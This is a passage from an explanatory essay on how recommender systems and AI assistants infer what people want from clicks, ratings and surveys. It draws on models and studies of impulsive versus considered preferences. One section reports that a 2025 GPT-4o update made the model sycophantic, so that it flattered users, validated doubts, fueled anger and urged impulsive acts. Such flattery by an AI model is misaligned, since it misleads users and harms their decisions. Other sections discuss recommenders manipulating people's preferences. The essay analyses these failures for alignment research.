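Better questions explain only part of the difference, because the full version of Compass also ran more than three times as many background searches and was the only version that inserted videos. Users' refinements may also have broadened their requests, so that more videos counted as matches. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited participants through personal connections and word of mouth.

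Users of the full version felt more in control of their feeds, and the two groups found their versions about equally easy to use. The full version's users also rated their time as better spent, but this difference was not statistically significant. The amount of unwanted content people saw did not differ significantly either. Both versions hid videos that users had asked to avoid, so the comparison could not show whether hiding them helps someone break a habit.

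## What the argument means for aligning AI systems

Compass could ask people what they meant, but many AI systems have to infer what people want from records of their behavior. To do that, a designer needs a model of how people's behavior differs from what they want. Counting every click as a want is also a model, which assumes the two never differ. The designer has to choose a model even with more records, because another year of the crime-show subscriber's log still wouldn't be enough to tell whether the subscriber wants to change.

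### Two selves sharing one user

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, worked out one such model mathematically. They cite Ekstrand and Willemsen for the point that standard models of users ignore conflicts between choices and preferences. Their opening example is a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will move it.

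In the model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share one user. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides. It also decides whether to visit the platform at all, knowing that the impulsive self may prolong the visit. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
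- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items, and the impulsive self then adds p/(1 − p) more. The user gains v − W from each wanted item and loses W on each extra one, which gives

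items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away and views nothing. The table shows four invented versions of a feed, with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More compulsive | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
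| Even more compulsive | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

With the original feed, the user views five items and gains 2 from each. The more compulsive feed shows the same five items, then five more that the user would rather have skipped. The user loses 1 on each of these, so visits become twice as long and half as beneficial. An A/B test that measured only session length would give the same result for this feed as for the more interesting one. In the last row, the user would lose 11.5 on the extra items, more than the 10 gained, so the user quits.

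Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p, the value that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a net benefit of zero. Here that happens at p = 10/11, with 15 items per visit. This weakens the Netflix commenter's argument that subscriptions keep the company's interests close to its members', because people in the model keep coming back as long as the service is even slightly better than nothing.

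Compulsive content isn't always bad for the user in the model. If the items that are hardest to resist are also more enjoyable, a moderate increase in p can leave the user better off. Session length can also be misleading even when everyone has self-control. A long series of instructional videos may keep people watching when one short video would have served them better. Session length is a good guide when no content is very compulsive and all of it has roughly the same value.

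Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out whether a platform is in that situation. If longer sessions go with greater satisfaction, the platform can rely more on behavior, much as Willemsen proposed. It could also ask people how much time they had wanted to spend. In the third row of the table, the answer would be half the time they spent. Minimizing that gap would be a poor goal in itself, though, because people who never visit the platform also don't regret time spent on it.

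The model shows what could happen and does not estimate how common it is. Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, and they assume that people correctly foresee how much time they will waste. Someone who underestimates that time might keep visiting a feed that leaves them worse off.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives a reason to expect algorithms to favor the impulsive self. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgments and more similar from person to person, so they are easier to predict. The system's own choices also influence the behavior it learns from. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman describes, participants saw unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs dominated, but their popularity varied widely between identical settings,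 and a song's quality was a poor guide to its success because the download counts partly reflected the ranking itself. Lerman also links such feedback to political polarization and poor mental health among adolescents, but acknowledges that researchers still debate whether social media causes the latter.

### Recommenders as practice for alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to people's intentions and values. In their 2019 essay, Vendrov and Nixon argued that recommenders were a good place to work on it. They wanted recommenders to optimize for what users would want if they had more information and more time to deliberate. Because billions of people use these systems, researchers could test ideas quickly and on real human goals. Organizations also constantly try to manipulate recommenders' rankings, which makes these systems a demanding test of robustness.

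Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1 to 10 percent of the problem of aligning far more capable AI, though Vendrov had "very low confidence" that such numbers meant anything. They also warned that success could create false confidence in methods that might later fail on more powerful systems.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that the essay offered little evidence that recommenders were doing harm. The authors later agreed and added a note saying so. Shah also described ways that optimizing for people's reflective judgments could go wrong. A company can afford to collect only some of these judgments, so it has to train a model to predict the rest, and the model may fail badly on unfamiliar cases. It might learn that encouraging people to do what they want is good, and then recommend posts that encourage suicide. The people surveyed may also differ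 from other users, so that a feed steers everyone away from mindless fun because a few thousand people disapproved of it. Or the judgments themselves may be poor, which was the worry about "unvirtuous fun". Shah concluded that the approach's effects were very uncertain, not that it would fail.

Vendrov and Nixon later developed their ideas with Jonathan Stray and others in *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), which examined how large platforms had tried to serve values other than engagement. Typically, designers noticed a problem such as clickbait, collected labeled examples, trained software to recognize it and adjusted the ranking. This often worked, but it dealt with one problem at a time, usually after the problem had spread, and favored problems that designers and their friends could see. A fix could also cause a new problem. For example, ranking by time spent instead of clicks may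 reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

As an alternative, Ekstrand and Willemsen proposed involving users in design, letting them correct the system as it runs, and asking for their informed judgments afterward. One of their examples suggests how participatory design might handle many decisions. A volunteer food delivery service had drivers, donors, recipients and staff each help build a computer model of their own preferences. The models then voted on how to match donations with recipients. The project's researchers reported that the algorithm distributed food better and that people considered it fairer. But a global platform is very different from one charity, and its users may not agree on what it is for.

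These proposals closely resemble Ekstrand and Willemsen's, but the 2021 paper does not cite them, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence. The link to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) is only slightly stronger. Ekstrand is one of its 21 authors, but it does not cite the 2016 paper either.

The 2022 synthesis lists "non-behavioral feedback" among the field's open problems. Its preferred solution is to survey a small share of users, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and rank items by the predictions. The synthesis says companies already did this but had published almost no research on it. Continuing to survey people lets a company check its predictions, which partly answers Shah's first objection. Further surveys do not help if respondents are unrepresentative or judge badly.

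Another method they describe starts from a rare but informative action. Researchers took the use of Twitter's "see less often" control as a sign that a person did not value a tweet, then used a statistical model to estimate what more common actions, such as likes and shares, implied about value. This method explicitly models how behavior relates to what people want, but it depends on the chosen action meaning what the researchers think it means.

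Stray and colleagues also report a problem with asking people whether they are satisfied. In one experiment, people were more satisfied with a feed when they had controls, even though the controls had random effects. The feeling of control that Compass gave its users is therefore weak evidence that they got the feed they wanted.

### A thumbs-up can be impulsive too

Letting users rate each answer may help AI chat assistants avoid fewer of these difficulties than it seems to. A rating differs from a click only in that users state a preference instead of revealing it through action, and they may not have thought about that preference in either case.

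| | Immediate | Considered |
|---|---|---|
| **Revealed by action** | Clicking on a video | Deciding to block an app |
| **Stated when asked** | Giving an answer a thumbs-up | Answering a reflective survey weeks later |

The table's categories are approximate, since someone can block an app in a fit of temper or rush through a survey, but they help explain what supports Ekstrand and Willemsen's argument. In their examples of people who want to change a habit, the behavior is immediate and the stated goal is considered. The goal deserves attention mainly because the person has thought about it, and stating it is only one way to express it. In the Twitter audit, people stated whether they wanted tweets they had just seen, so their answers are closer to a thumbs-up than to the later survey.

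OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT shows why this argument matters. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong with an update that made its model more sycophantic. During training, several reward signals score the model's answers, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified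 the shift.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release specifically tracked sycophancy. In a small A/B test, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The company later said this was "the wrong call".

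So explicit ratings were not enough, even alongside an A/B test. The case doesn't prove that the ratings caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and gave only an early assessment of their effects. The ratings still had some use. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and that user feedback was among the evidence it monitored after the release.

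The warning before release came from experienced staff who had spent time with the model and knew the company's written principles for its behavior. Their judgments were more considered than a quick rating, but they were not the users' own. This supports Ekstrand and Willemsen's view that designers need expert judgment as well as data and user input. It also means OpenAI's values, as well as its users' preferences, helped determine what counted as a good answer.

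OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery, but it may not if flattery keeps them from learning that they are wrong. Someone whose assistant praises a bad business plan may remain satisfied until the money runs out, because they need accurate information as well as time to reach a considered judgment.

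### Beyond stated and revealed preferences

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, define a considered preference as what a person would choose with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control. The subscriber may have watched crime shows because they didn't know about other shows, had few to choose from or acted on impulse, and the definition rules out choices made for those reasons.

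Lazar and colleagues propose recommenders built on large language models, the technology behind chat assistants. These would keep a description of a person's goals in plain language, search the web for material that fits, and explain their choices. The person could correct the description directly instead of spending weeks clicking on different things to change it. They cite research in which recommenders with written preference profiles performed about as well as matrix factorization. This suggests that a readable profile need not make recommendations less accurate, but it doesn't show that the profile captures considered preferences.

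Nobody can directly observe what a person would choose under ideal conditions, so the system still has to guess. Lazar and colleagues admit that there is "no easy solution" to the effort their approach may demand of users. They also note that no one had yet shown that current language models could represent a person's values stably over time, and that attackers could hijack an assistant that holds a detailed personal profile.

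Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, start from a different problem. A recommender can improve its predictions by making people more predictable, and so may change the preferences it is supposed to learn. Preventing all such changes would be a mistake, because people sometimes welcome them. For example, one author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them.

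Ashton and Franklin therefore want systems to learn meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Two people may enjoy crime shows equally, but one is happy to enjoy them and the other wishes they didn't. The second person has a guilty pleasure, but may not want to give it up. A system could ask people whether they want to change instead of assuming it from their guilt, which offers some protection against Shah's "unvirtuous fun" problem. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and let them say whether that is right.

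They also suggest asking for a person's consent before showing them something likely to change their preferences. This requires knowing how the system's recommendations affect people, which Stray and colleagues list as a major open problem. Ashton and Franklin also acknowledge that a recommender could manipulate someone's meta-preferences first and then obtain their consent.

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Vendrov and Franklin, doubt that adding more preferences solves the problem. A ranking of options shows what a person prefers but not why. Someone might put career before relationships out of ambition or because of family pressure, and the ranking would be the same. Definitions of better preferences rely on outside judgments, such as what counts as full information. This criticism applies to both considered preferences and meta-preferences.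 Edelman and colleagues also think that writing values down as plain text is not enough, because text alone does not specify what a value is or how one value supports another.

They propose "thick models of value", which would represent people's values, the reasons behind them and the social norms around them. An assistant asked about health might then work out that the person cares about vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible. Knowing the reason would help it give suitable advice in a situation the person had never mentioned.

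Edelman and colleagues describe this approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. It would also have to separate values from tastes, fads and addictions without imposing one view of a good life. They compare their models to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but leaves people free to choose what to say. But people disagree much more about what counts as a value than about what counts as a sentence. A person who plays video games for five hours a day may call it a passion while their family calls it an addiction, and a system that has to classify it cannot stay neutral.
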